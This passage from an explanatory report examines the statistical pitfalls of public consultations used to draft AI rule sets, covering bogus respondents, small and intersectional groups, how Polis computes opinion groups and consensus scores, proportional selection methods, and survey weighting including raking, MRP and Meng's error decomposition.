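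The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but for a 5% minority it cuts the power to detect a 20-point gap from 79% to about 16%, even when everyone votes. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results the organiser reports, and usually keeps more of the real ones.

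In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people of different ages, genders and ethnicities to rate how harmful AI-generated images were, then measured whether members of each group agreed more with one another than with everyone else. Of the 41 scores in their main comparison, 12 were significant at the 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons, only three remained significant: those for Black raters as a whole, Black Millennials and Black members of Generation Z. Some of the other nine may also reflect real differences, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

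Statistical corrections don't correct for people who lie about who they are. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined a survey of 11,114 American adults whom survey companies had recruited online. Mercer asked them four questions such as whether they used a social network that does not exist or had ever visited the International Space Station, and 18% gave at least one answer that was almost certainly false.

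These respondents disproportionately claimed to be Hispanic or under 30, and many of those claims were probably false. The share flagged by the questions was 22 percentage points higher among those who said they were Hispanic than among non-Hispanic white respondents. An earlier study by the Pew Research Center, where Mercer works, found that average errors in opt-in surveys were nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the general population. In another Pew survey, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

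Bogus respondents also tend to say yes to everything, so in a consultation they would agree with every statement. Suppose that 60% of Hispanic participants and 60% of everyone else really support a statement. If 20% of the people who claim to be Hispanic are bogus and always agree, but only 3% of the others are, measured support will be 68% in the first group and about 61% in the second. Bogus answers create the entire seven-point difference, and adding more participants would only make it look more certain. They can also hide real objections. If only 40% of Hispanic participants really supported the statement, measured support would be 52%, and the 20-point gap between the groups would shrink to nine.

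Screening can help, but some methods exclude many more respondents than others. Before any screening, 13% of respondents who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, most of which should rarely get a yes. Removing everyone who failed a trap question brought that share down to 2% or less in every group. A commercial prescreening service worked about as well overall, but would have excluded nearly half of the respondents. Matching people to voter records removed 64% and made the problem worse, because genuine respondents were more likely to refuse to give their names. For a consultation that needs to keep as many minority members as possible, trap questions look like the best of the three.

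Some false differences come from careless answers rather than dishonest ones. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which describes a large collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, calls for more work on separating sincere disagreement from noise caused by rater error, poor task design or unclear material.

### People who belong to several small groups

If 5% of participants belong to one minority and 10% to another, and the two are unrelated, only 0.5% belong to both. In a pool of 1,000 that is five people, and the average statement, with 140 votes, has less than one vote from them. Each further characteristic makes the groups smaller and adds comparisons, which leads to more false alarms.

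*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that, in a study of medical AI, 75% of groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for adequate statistical power. The share fell to 31% for combinations of two characteristics and to zero for combinations of three. The largest estimated difference appeared in a group with a lot of statistical uncertainty. The framework therefore assesses how badly a group is affected separately from how well the data can show it. In a simulation, ranking groups by severity alone always put a small, badly affected group ahead of a large one with a trivial problem. A ranking that also took power into account did so 94% of the time.

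Merging demographic categories is a common way to raise statistical power. *DICES Dataset* limited its number of categories partly for this reason. But a broad category can hide differences within it. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, members of Generation Z as a whole agreed with one another only slightly more than with everyone else, while Black members of that generation had the highest score of any group on this measure.

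Overlapping groups also make it hard to tell which characteristic matters. If young participants in a consultation are more often Hispanic, an apparent difference between young and old may actually be a difference between Hispanic and other participants. Comparing one characteristic at a time cannot separate the two. Researchers therefore often use multilevel models, as *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) does. These models estimate the effects of the characteristics together and use data from larger groups to improve the estimates for small ones.

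### Ways to improve detection, and their costs

Oversampling means recruiting a larger proportion of participants from a minority than its share of the population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, recruiting 200 of 1,000 participants from it instead of 50 gives the average statement 28 votes from the group and raises the power to detect a 20-point gap from 18% to 47%. Reaching 80% power while keeping the other 950 participants would take about 555 members of the group.

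Oversampling also makes it more likely that someone proposes the minority's ideas. Suppose one in five members of the group holds a certain view and nobody else does. With 50 members, ten people hold it, and the chance that none of them writes is 0.842¹⁰, or 18%. With 200 members, 40 people hold it, and the chance falls to 0.1%.

Rastogi and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and paid each rater $22.50, or roughly $16,000 in all. They would have needed to sample about 4,800 people at random to find 24 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, which would have cost $108,000 for that group alone. Recruiting through Prolific was cheaper because the platform already had data on its members' characteristics.

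Organisers who oversample have to choose in advance which minorities to oversample. Rastogi and colleagues included two genders and five ethnic groups, so their data cannot be used to detect the preferences of other groups. Organisers also have to give the extra participants less weight when they calculate overall support, which makes the result slightly less precise. In the example with 200 members, the weighted pool of 1,000 gives about the same precision as an unweighted sample of 877. Oversampling from an online panel may also attract more impostors. The Pew Research Center suggests that bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers seek out these groups.

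Organisers can also choose which statements particular participants see. If the 50 members of a 5% group each cast 38 votes, the organisers could show them all the same 38 statements. Each of these statements would then have 50 minority votes, and the power to detect a 20-point gap would rise from 18% to about 67%. The remaining 237 statements would have no minority votes. Someone has to choose the 38, and the software needs a record of who belongs to the group before voting begins. Polis lets organisers ask about group membership with statements such as "I currently own a cat", which participants answer like any other.

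Halpern and colleagues point out that directing votes requires control over which statements the platform shows to each participant. Polis already has its own formula for this, but they suggest that it could be combined with their method, with each used to choose some of the statements or to serve some of the participants.

Organisers can instead shorten the list. Across Gelauff's conversations, lists with 10% more statements were associated with only about 2% more votes per participant. If the same relationship held within a consultation, halving the list would reduce each person's votes by about 12% but raise the votes per statement by about 75%. Anthropic's average of 140 votes per statement would rise to 245, and the power to detect the preferences of a 5% group would rise from 18% to 28%. Gelauff compared different conversations and did not run an experiment, so shortening any one list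 could have a different effect.

A shorter list also makes it harder for a minority to get its own statements in front of voters, because moderators have to reject more of what people write. For 1,000 people to vote on every statement without each casting more votes than usual, the list could contain only about 35 statements. If moderators choose these by how often people proposed similar ideas, they will remove minority proposals before anyone votes. Merging statements that mean the same thing avoids this but takes more work.

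Organisers can also publish a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each group. If four of seven minority voters agree with a statement, observed support is 57%, but the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 84%. If 28 of 50 agree, it runs from about 42% to 69%. Intervals add no information, but they prevent readers from taking "no significant difference" to mean that the minority agrees with everyone else. They require demographic data linked to votes, and figures for very small groups may reveal how individuals voted. Huang and colleagues left such data out of their analysis, but say that a breakdown could help ensure adequate representation of marginalised people.

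### Outvoted minorities

Organisers can know exactly what a minority wants and still leave it out of the rule set. If a group making up 5% of participants unanimously supports a statement, it adds at most five points to overall support, so the statement still needs the support of 68.4% of everyone else to pass a 70% cut-off. The remedies above do not help here, because more votes would make the organisers more certain of the minority's view, but only a different selection rule would change the outcome.

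Halpern and colleagues show that even a large minority can go unrepresented. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, a list of the most supported comments contains only comments from the first set. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* raises the same objection to training models directly on people's preferences, because minority preferences are absorbed into the majority's.

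Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group rated unsafe on average but the others rated safe. They found 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, among the 450 images that concerned bias. An average over all raters would probably label most of these images safe.

Halpern and colleagues' adaptive method aims for an alternative standard called justified representation. If n people choose a list of k items, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same item should include someone who approves of at least one item on the list. With 1,000 participants and 95 items, a group of 11 is large enough. A stronger version entitles larger groups to more items if they agree on enough of them.

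They tested this on 13 sets of Polis data, after filling in the missing votes with predictions. Even with access to every vote, choosing the comments with the most support failed in 38% of cases to reach a score that guarantees the stronger version. They also chose ten comments for 608 users of two opposing political forums on Reddit. When they chose the most popular comments, about a quarter of the users approved of one or none. A proportional method cut this to less than a tenth, but it also cut the share who approved of seven or more from about 60% to 40%.

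The standard may protect minorities less in an AI rule set than these results suggest. Halpern and colleagues removed every Polis comment with more than 60% support before the test, because almost any list that includes comments nearly everyone supports satisfies the standard. A constitution consists largely of such statements. A minority that agrees with rules about honesty and respect would count as represented even if the list left out the one rule that specifically concerns it.

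Anthropic also used group-aware consensus to protect minorities, but this measure protects only the opinion groups that Polis identifies. Suppose Polis finds two groups of 500, and one of them contains all 50 members of a minority, who all reject a statement that 95% of everyone else supports. Agreement is 85.5% in their group and 95% in the other, which gives a score of 0.81, well above the cut-off of 0.723.

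## Opinion groups computed from incomplete votes

Huang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's consultation, Polis found one opinion group of 708 people and another of 386. These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants, perhaps because Polis counted some people twice. If Polis had grouped people differently, the same votes would have given different scores and possibly a different list of principles.

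### From votes to groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software they helped to build turns the vote matrix into groups:

1. It records an agree as 1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. It drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
4. It reduces each participant's row of votes to a position on a two-dimensional map.
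5. It divides the map into two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that separates people best.

Polis places participants in opinion groups only if they cast at least seven votes or answered everything available to them. The others belong to no group, so their votes don't enter the consensus score. Small and colleagues call the seven-vote limit somewhat arbitrary. Close to 2,000 people took part in the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, but only 1,238 remained after this limit and moderation were applied. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

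Filling in the empty cells affects far more of the matrix. Participants in Anthropic's consultation answered 14% of cells, so 86% of the numbers used to draw the map are averages. Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this attributes views to participants that they never expressed.

It also pulls people with few votes towards the centre of the map, whatever they think. The software partly corrects for this by multiplying each participant's position by √(C / Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the participant voted on. Suppose two people hold identical views, but one voted on 38 of 275 statements and the other on 152. The correction reduces the second person's distance from the centre from about four times the first person's to about twice.

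Small and colleagues had also found a fault in this correction. The software counted rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them. With about 850 rejected statements, as in Anthropic's consultation, this would shrink the multiplier for someone with 38 votes from 2.7 to 1.1. They planned to fix it in a later release, but it is unclear whether they had done so by 2023.

The map comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which participants' votes vary most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the Taiwanese discussion, the first direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variation. The second captured 6.2%, so the map left out about 72%. Grossi adds that the method was not designed for yes-or-no data.

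Polis forms groups using k-means clustering. The software places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. It compares the results for two to five groups by their silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group. Polis adopts a new number of groups only after it scores best four times in a row. Since the comparison starts at two, the software will normally split participants into groups even when there are no real divisions between them.

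### How the number of groups changes the score

Small and colleagues define group-aware consensus as

group-aware consensus = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

where "agrees" and "votes" are the numbers within one group. The added votes are the shrinkage described earlier, applied to each group separately. A pass counts as a vote without agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagree.

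Suppose 85% of every group agrees with a statement, and each group has enough votes that the added ones hardly matter. With two groups, the score is 0.85², or about 0.72, which is close to Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. With three groups, it is 0.85³, or about 0.61.

| Number of groups | Score with 85% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
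| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

A statement with 88% agreement in every group would score 0.77 with two groups and pass, but 0.68 with three groups and fail. Changing the number of groups can therefore remove a principle even if nobody changes their vote.

In Anthropic's case the cut-off would have moved too, because the list had a fixed length. Because each group's rate enters the product once, regardless of the group's size, an extra group can change the order of statements, but not the order of those that all groups support equally.

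Suppose 95% of group A and 78% of group B agree with a statement about creativity, while 85% of each group agrees with one about privacy. The creativity statement scores 0.74 and the privacy statement 0.72. If the software splits B into two halves that vote alike, creativity falls to 0.58 and privacy to 0.61, so privacy moves ahead. If it splits A instead, creativity scores 0.70 and stays ahead.

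Because each group contributes one factor to the score, whatever its size, members of small groups also have more influence. One person in Anthropic's group of 386 changed their group's agreement rate almost twice as much as one person in the group of 708 changed theirs. The score therefore weights votes unequally, even though nobody assigned weights to them.

The added votes matter most when few people have voted. If three members of a group vote and all agree, the formula gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.80. If 30 vote and all agree, it gives 31/32, or 0.97. To pass 0.723, a statement needs at least five unanimous voters in each group when there are two groups, and at least eight in each when there are three. If nobody in a group has voted on the statement, that group contributes 0.5, so the statement fails however popular it is elsewhere.

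Separating off a small group can therefore lower a statement's score even if the group's members agree with the statement as often as everyone else. If 90% of voters in every group agree and two groups cast 70 votes each, the expected score is 0.79. If the software separates off a third group that cast 7 of the 140 votes, the expected score falls to 0.64.

### Recomputing the groups from the final votes

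Polis updates the groups as votes arrive. Each update starts from the previous one's map axes, group centres and number of groups, which speeds up the calculation and keeps the display steady. The final groups therefore depend partly on the order in which people voted.

Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 conversations from the final votes, keeping Polis's other settings. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. Polis had reported five groups in 3 of the 114 conversations with a recorded count, while the new calculation produced five groups in 12.

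Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate. Choosing the number of groups is difficult even under good conditions, and the votes alone may not be enough to determine it. But the 33 increases would matter a lot for a rule set with a fixed cut-off, because each extra group multiplies every score by a number below one. Gelauff did not calculate consensus scores, so we can't tell from the comparison how many statements would have been selected or dropped.

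Gelauff ran the map calculation from six different random starting points for each of 180 conversations, and the groups were identical in 97.8% of cases. Organisers who only rerun the final calculation with new random numbers could therefore conclude that the groups are stable when a different order of votes would have changed them.

Gelauff also tried to reproduce the groups Polis had reported, but failed. The exported data contain the final state but not the intermediate states or the times of the updates, and Gelauff found several faults in the code. Anyone who recalculates the groups also has to blank out the votes on rejected statements, because Polis ignores these statements when grouping but leaves their votes in the export. Huang and colleagues published their own calculations, which should make it easier to check how they got two groups and whether another method would find a third.

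### Which statements participants see

Polis also influences which cells of the matrix get filled. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, part of the platform's documentation, explains that the software favours statements that help to place people on the map, that are likely to foster consensus, or that are new. It draws each participant's next statement at random, with probabilities proportional to

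priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement so far, a is (agrees + 1) / (S + 2), and p is (passes + 1) / (S + 2). E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map. The last factor boosts new statements. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 3 after ten votes, and close to 1 after many.

Agree votes raise a statement's priority and disagree votes lower it. Gelauff calculates that if two statements have the same E, one with ten agrees and no other votes has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagrees. With 30 unanimous votes on each, the ratio is 961. If neither statement has passes, one that 24 of 30 voters support has 3.7 times the priority of one that 12 of 30 support.

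Divisive statements can make up for some of this if they have a higher E. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says divisive statements are more likely to appear because they show which group a participant belongs to. This helps a minority only if its disagreement with others affects the map.

Passes lower a statement's priority the most, because they reduce both a and (1 − p). If the first three voters all pass on a statement, its priority is 1/256 of what it would be if all three had agreed. When 20% of people would pass on a statement, the first three voters will all pass by chance about once in 125 times, and few later participants may then see it. The risk is probably greater for statements on topics most people know little about, such as how an AI system should work with a screen reader.

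A statement that Polis shows less often gets fewer votes, so its measured support is less precise. If most voters support it, the votes added by the consensus formula also lower its score more. The order in which Polis shows statements also undermines the correction for people with few votes. Small and colleagues concede that this correction assumes early votes are typical of later ones, whereas Polis tends to show divisive statements first.

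Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software fault gave all statements equal priority, as was the case before 2018. The same people could therefore have seen a different selection of statements in 2025 than in 2024, even if the organisers had changed nothing. Anthropic's consultation took place in 2023, when the formula was meant to apply.

Gelauff suggests using the fault as a natural experiment. If routing partly explains why participants' statements win majority support more often than the organisers' opening statements, the difference should change in conversations from the faulty period. Researchers would first need to identify which conversations the fault affected.

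### What incomplete votes can guarantee

Polis's grouping and scoring come with no proof that the result represents the participants. Halpern and colleagues study what can be proved when each person votes on only a few statements. Their standard, justified representation, doesn't require computing groups, and the sets of people it protects can overlap.

Support figures do not show whether the same people support different statements. Suppose organisers want a list of two statements. Half of the participants approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve of both statements 2 and 3. Statement 1 has to be on the list, because half of the participants approve of nothing else. But all three statements have 50% support, so the organisers cannot tell this from the support figures. To see which statements share supporters, they need people who voted on at least two of the three.

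For longer lists of statements, methods that decide in advance who sees what may need people who voted on the same three, four or more statements. If 1,002 participants each vote on 38 of 275 statements chosen at random, an average of about 19 people vote on both statements in a pair. The average falls to 2.5 people for three statements and 0.3 for four, so in most sets of four, nobody has voted on all the statements. This is why these methods need so many participants.

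Halpern and colleagues' adaptive method starts with an arbitrary list of statements. Each participant adds 1 point to the list's score for the first statement they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. A new statement therefore adds more per supporter if it appeals to people who approve of nothing on the list than if it appeals to people who already approve of several statements. The software shows new participants the whole list and some other statements, estimates how much each of the other statements would raise the average score, and replaces the least useful statement on the list with the best of them. It stops when no addition would raise the score by much.

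Every participant therefore has to vote on more statements than the list contains. For a list of 95 statements, each participant must cast at least 96 votes, about two and a half times the average in Anthropic's consultation.

The number of participants is a bigger problem. Halpern and colleagues' formula requires up to 2.2 billion participants to choose 5 statements from 100 with 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, or up to 6.5 million if only groups twice as large as usual are entitled to representation. These figures allow for the worst possible pattern of opinions.

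Real opinions seem to be much easier to represent. In the tests on Polis data, a refined version of the method reused old votes and showed promising statements more often. With 87 to 1,000 participants casting 20 votes each, it reached the score that guarantees the stronger form of representation in 83% of cases, compared with 62% for choosing the most popular statements. In the other cases, the guarantee still held for groups a third larger than the standard requires. The tests covered only lists of five to ten statements.

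The guarantee also doesn't cover statements submitted too late for enough people to vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions.

### Which minorities the score protects

Group-aware consensus gives a large minority close to a veto. If 95% of Anthropic's larger group and 40% of its smaller group had agreed with a statement, overall support would have been about 76%, enough to pass a simple 70% cut-off, but the statement's group-aware consensus score would have been only 0.38. Small and colleagues defend the measure as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

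In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the underlying assumption that a statement is representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. Ordinary polling is based instead on the assumption that a good sample reproduces the opinions of the whole population. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to represent it. If they are right, collecting more data cannot settle whether the statement with 76% support and a score of 0.38 belongs in a rule set, so organisers have to decide what they want the list to represent.

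A proportional method protects minorities differently, by entitling them to have something included. A proportional list might therefore include both of the opposing statements about the common good and individual liberty that Anthropic's consultation excluded, which would give the AI model conflicting instructions. Group-aware consensus avoids many such conflicts, but it gives a minority no way to add a rule that other groups reject.

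Another option Grossi describes is to maximise the number of participants who approve of at least one statement on the list. This would do little to shape a constitution, because a single statement about honesty might satisfy nearly everyone, and the majority could then fill the other 94 places with whatever it prefers.

Polis is unlikely to find small groups, and a group it misses gets no veto. On any statement, the variation in votes due to a gap between a group and everyone else is w(1 − w) × gap², where w is the group's share of participants. For a 5% group, w(1 − w) is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a group that makes up half the participants, so the smaller group's gap has to be about 2.3 times as wide to produce the same variation. Otherwise, its disagreement is likely to be part of the variation that Polis's opinion map leaves out.

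A small group may not get its own cluster even if it stands out on the map. Suppose 950 participants lie along a line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and another 50 lie in a similar curve centred three standard deviations away. If k-means is set to find two groups, it splits the 950 near the middle and puts the 50 in with the nearer half. This is because k-means minimises the average squared distance from people to their group's centre, which is about 0.6 for this split and about 0.9 for the split that best separates the minority.

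Grossi points out that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their group, and that fairer clustering methods exist. Organisers could also define the groups themselves, for example by disability or ethnicity, if they collected the data. But multiplying across many small groups can make a statement fail even when every voter agrees. With seven votes from each of ten groups, the score would be (8/9)¹⁰, or 0.31. To protect that many groups, organisers would need far more votes from each, or a different formula, such as the lowest agreement rate in any group.

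## Post-stratification and other weighting

Group-aware consensus gives members of small opinion groups more influence as a side effect of its formula. Organisers can also change people's influence on purpose, to correct for differences in makeup between the participants and the target population. In post-stratification, they weight participants after the vote so that each group counts in proportion to its share of that population.

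Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of the target population but only 100 of 1,000 participants. One statement says that an AI system should remember what users told it in earlier conversations. 40% of participants over 60 and 75% of younger participants support it. The cut-off is 70% support.

### Cell weighting

The simplest method divides the pool into groups, or cells, and gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

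weight = share of the target population / share of the participant pool

Participants over 60 get a weight of 0.30 / 0.10, or 3, and the others get 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78. Without weights, support is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 75% = 71.5%, and the statement passes the 70% threshold. With weights, support is 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 75% = 64.5%, and it fails. Support falls below the threshold when people over 60 count for more than a seventh of the total.

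Weighting costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on the answers of 100 people. The effective sample size shows how much:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.778²) ≈ 692, so the weighted pool is about as precise as 692 people with equal weights.

If only 140 participants vote on the statement, about 14 of them are over 60. Weighting then reduces the effective number of votes to 97 and raises the standard error from 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The weighted figure is still more accurate if participants answer as other people of their age would, because the unweighted figure is then 7 points too high and has a typical total error of √(7² + 3.8²), or 8.0 points. The statement wrongly passes in about 65% of consultations without weights and 12% with them. Weighting would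 increase the typical total error only if the statement had fewer than about two dozen votes.

Because most of the vote matrix is empty, organisers also have to decide whether to calculate weights once for the whole pool or separately for each statement. If only 8 of the 140 people who voted on a statement are over 60, a pool-wide weight of 3 gives their age group 19% of the total weight. Recalculating the weights for that statement restores the group's share to 30%, but each of the eight then has a weight of 5.25, and the effective number of votes falls to 67.

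### Raking and trimming

Cell weighting becomes impractical when organisers want to correct for several characteristics at once. Six age groups, five levels of education, five ethnic groups and four regions make 600 cells, and many would be empty in a pool of 1,000 people.

Raking needs only the population's overall figures for each characteristic, called margins. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes it as the most common method for weighting opinion surveys. The software adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on the first characteristic, then does the same for the second. The second adjustment usually upsets the first match, so the software repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match.

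Suppose 60% of participants have a university degree, compared with 40% of the population. The table shows how many people each cell counts for at each stage:

| Cell | Participants | After adjusting for age | After adjusting for education | Final count | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, degree | 80 | 240 | 149 | 174 | 2.18 |
| Over 60, no degree | 20 | 60 | 101 | 126 | 6.28 |
| Younger, degree | 520 | 404 | 251 | 226 | 0.43 |
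| Younger, no degree | 380 | 296 | 499 | 474 | 1.25 |

After the first adjustment for education, people over 60 make up only 25% of the weighted total, so the software adjusts for age again. After three cycles, the age and education margins are both within a tenth of a percentage point of their targets.

If education makes no difference to support among people of the same age, adding it to the weights leaves the estimate at 64.5% but reduces the effective sample size from 692 to 538. Weighting on a characteristic unrelated to the answers therefore makes the estimate less precise without reducing bias. This is hard to avoid because organisers normally use one set of weights for the whole list of statements, and education may matter for some statements but not others.

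Raking can also leave the shares of people with combinations of characteristics wrong. In the example, 80% of participants over 60 have a degree. The final weights reduce this to 58%, but the true figure could be 35%. Mercer and colleagues guarded against such errors by also matching pairs of demographic characteristics, such as age and education.

Each of the 20 participants over 60 without a degree counts for over 14 times as much as a younger graduate. Trimming caps such extreme weights. If organisers weight by age alone and cap the weights at 2, people over 60 count for 22% of the total instead of 30%. Support is then 67.2%, and the effective sample size rises from 692 to 858.

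Whether trimming is worthwhile depends on the number of votes, because the cap brings back 2.7 points of bias. With 140 votes, the typical total error rises slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0 points. With 35 votes, it falls from 9.5 to 8.8. The choice of cap is a judgement, and a cap below 1.17 would let the statement pass again. In Mercer and colleagues' study, the Pew Research Center trimmed intermediate weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles when it combined several methods, but did not trim the final weights.

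### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) keeps the detailed cells without relying on each cell's few votes:

1. A statistical model uses all the votes to estimate how support varies with age, education and other characteristics.
2. The model predicts support in every cell, and pulls the estimates for small cells towards what it expects of similar people.
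3. The organisers average the predictions, counting each cell in proportion to its share of the population.

About three of the 140 votes come from people over 60 without a degree, who count for 12.6% of the total after raking. If all three vote in favor when 40% support would be typical of the group, raking overestimates overall support by about 7.5 points. A model that predicts 40% support in this group and gives that prediction the weight of ten votes would instead estimate (3 × 100% + 10 × 40%) / 13, or 54%. The overall error would then be 1.7 points. Real models estimate the prediction's weight from the data.

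*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post responding to Mercer and colleagues, argues that complex methods such as MRP help mainly because they let researchers adjust for more characteristics. Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP. They point out that it needs a separate model for each question, which may suit an election poll but can be inefficient for a survey on many topics. For Anthropic's 275 statements, MRP would have required 275 models, or one large model for all of them.

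MRP also requires knowing how many people in the population fall into each cell. If no single survey provides this, organisers might have to combine several and fill the gaps with predictions, as Mercer and colleagues did for other methods.

Pulling a group's estimate towards the answers of similar people can hide a real difference that the model does not predict. If the model predicted that the 14 voters over 60 would answer like the pool as a whole, and again gave its prediction the weight of ten votes, it would estimate their support at 53% instead of 40%. Estimated overall support would be about 68%.

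### Traits nobody measured

Weights correct only for characteristics that organisers have measured and whose distribution in the population they know. Suppose that in both age groups, half of the population is interested in AI but 90% of participants are, and that support for the statement is 20 percentage points higher among interested people than among others of the same age.

Weighting by age still gives 64.5%, but true support is then 32% among people over 60 and 67% among younger people, or 56.5% overall. The unweighted figure was 15 points too high, and weighting by age removes only 7 of those points.

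Organisers could ask participants how interested they are in AI and weight by the answers, provided a good survey of the population included the same question. Weighting still could not make up for people who are entirely absent, such as those Anthropic's screening questions excluded, because they gave no responses to weight.

### Meng's decomposition of survey error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error of any sample average into three factors:

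error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which for agreement with a statement is √(p(1 − p)). The remaining factor, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and agreeing. It is close to zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part. The equation holds however people came to take part, as long as their recorded answers are genuine.

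If the population in the example is 260 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States, the second factor is about 510 and σ is 0.48. The unweighted error of 7 points corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.0003, which means supporters of the statement were 38% more likely to take part than opponents.

Meng also derives an effective sample size that accounts for bias, approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²). For an error of 7 points, it is about 47. If interest in AI leaves an error of 8 points after weighting, the pool of 1,000 is about as accurate as a random sample of 38 people. The usual formula gives 692 because it accounts for the unequal weights but not for the remaining bias.

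Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for this problem, and it becomes more misleading as the sample grows. An error of 7 points is about 5 standard errors with 1,000 participants and about 10 with 4,000. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, also predicts that the usual intervals around large, biased samples will miss the true value.

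Meng warns that if ρ stays the same, errors grow with the square root of population size. But a consultation of 1,000 people is not necessarily less accurate for a large country than for a small one. If supporters are 38% more likely to take part in both countries, ρ is smaller in the large one and the error is 7 points in each.

For a weighted average, the equation becomes

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²) / f) × σ

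where ρ_w is the correlation between agreeing and a person's weight, with non-participants at zero. CV is the standard deviation of the participants' weights divided by their mean. In the example, CV² is 0.44, which makes the second factor 1.2 times as large. Weighting therefore reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by more than about 17%. Age weights easily achieve this in the example, even when interest in AI leaves 8 of the 15 points uncorrected.

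### Tests against official records

*Big data, big problems* (2021) explains that researchers can solve Meng's equation for ρ once they know the true value for a population. Nobody knows what a whole population thinks about AI rules, but health authorities keep records of vaccinations.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and Flaxman (2021) tested Meng's account on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. The largest survey, which recruited through Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week, while one by the Census Bureau received about 75,000, according to the study's preprint, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). An earlier version, *Big Data Significantly Overestimates COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), reported that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 20 percentage points in April 2021.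 Of the three surveys in that version, the larger ones had larger errors.

A notice from Jesus College, Oxford, compares the reliability of such data to that of a random sample of 10 people. This fits the size of the error, since a sample that size typically misses a figure near 50% by 16 points.

German surveys had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. The confidence intervals of 29 surveys did not include the official figure. Of these, 24 overestimated vaccination and five underestimated it, so organisers cannot assume that errors always go in the same direction.

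Vaccination may be an unusually hard case if the people who answer surveys are also the ones who follow health advice. Mercer and colleagues covered a wider range of topics using online opt-in panels, where people sign up to take surveys. They compared answers from over 30,000 interviews, drawn from three panel companies, with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. It was under 4 points for half the benchmarks, but 20 for owning a tablet, 29 for volunteering and 32 for voting in the 2014 election.

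Raking by demographic characteristics reduced the average error only to 7.7 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.3. The lowest average error, 6.0 points, came from large samples and matching, which keeps only the respondents who most closely resemble the members of a representative sample. That was still only about 30% below the original error. More complicated methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. With raking on both sets of characteristics, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents reduced the margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 points but left the average error at 6.3.

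The extra characteristics helped most where they were relevant. For political engagement, they reduced the average error from 22.3 points without weights to 10.6. Weighting by AI use or trust in technology companies might help a consultation on AI more than adding another demographic category, although nobody appears to have tested this.

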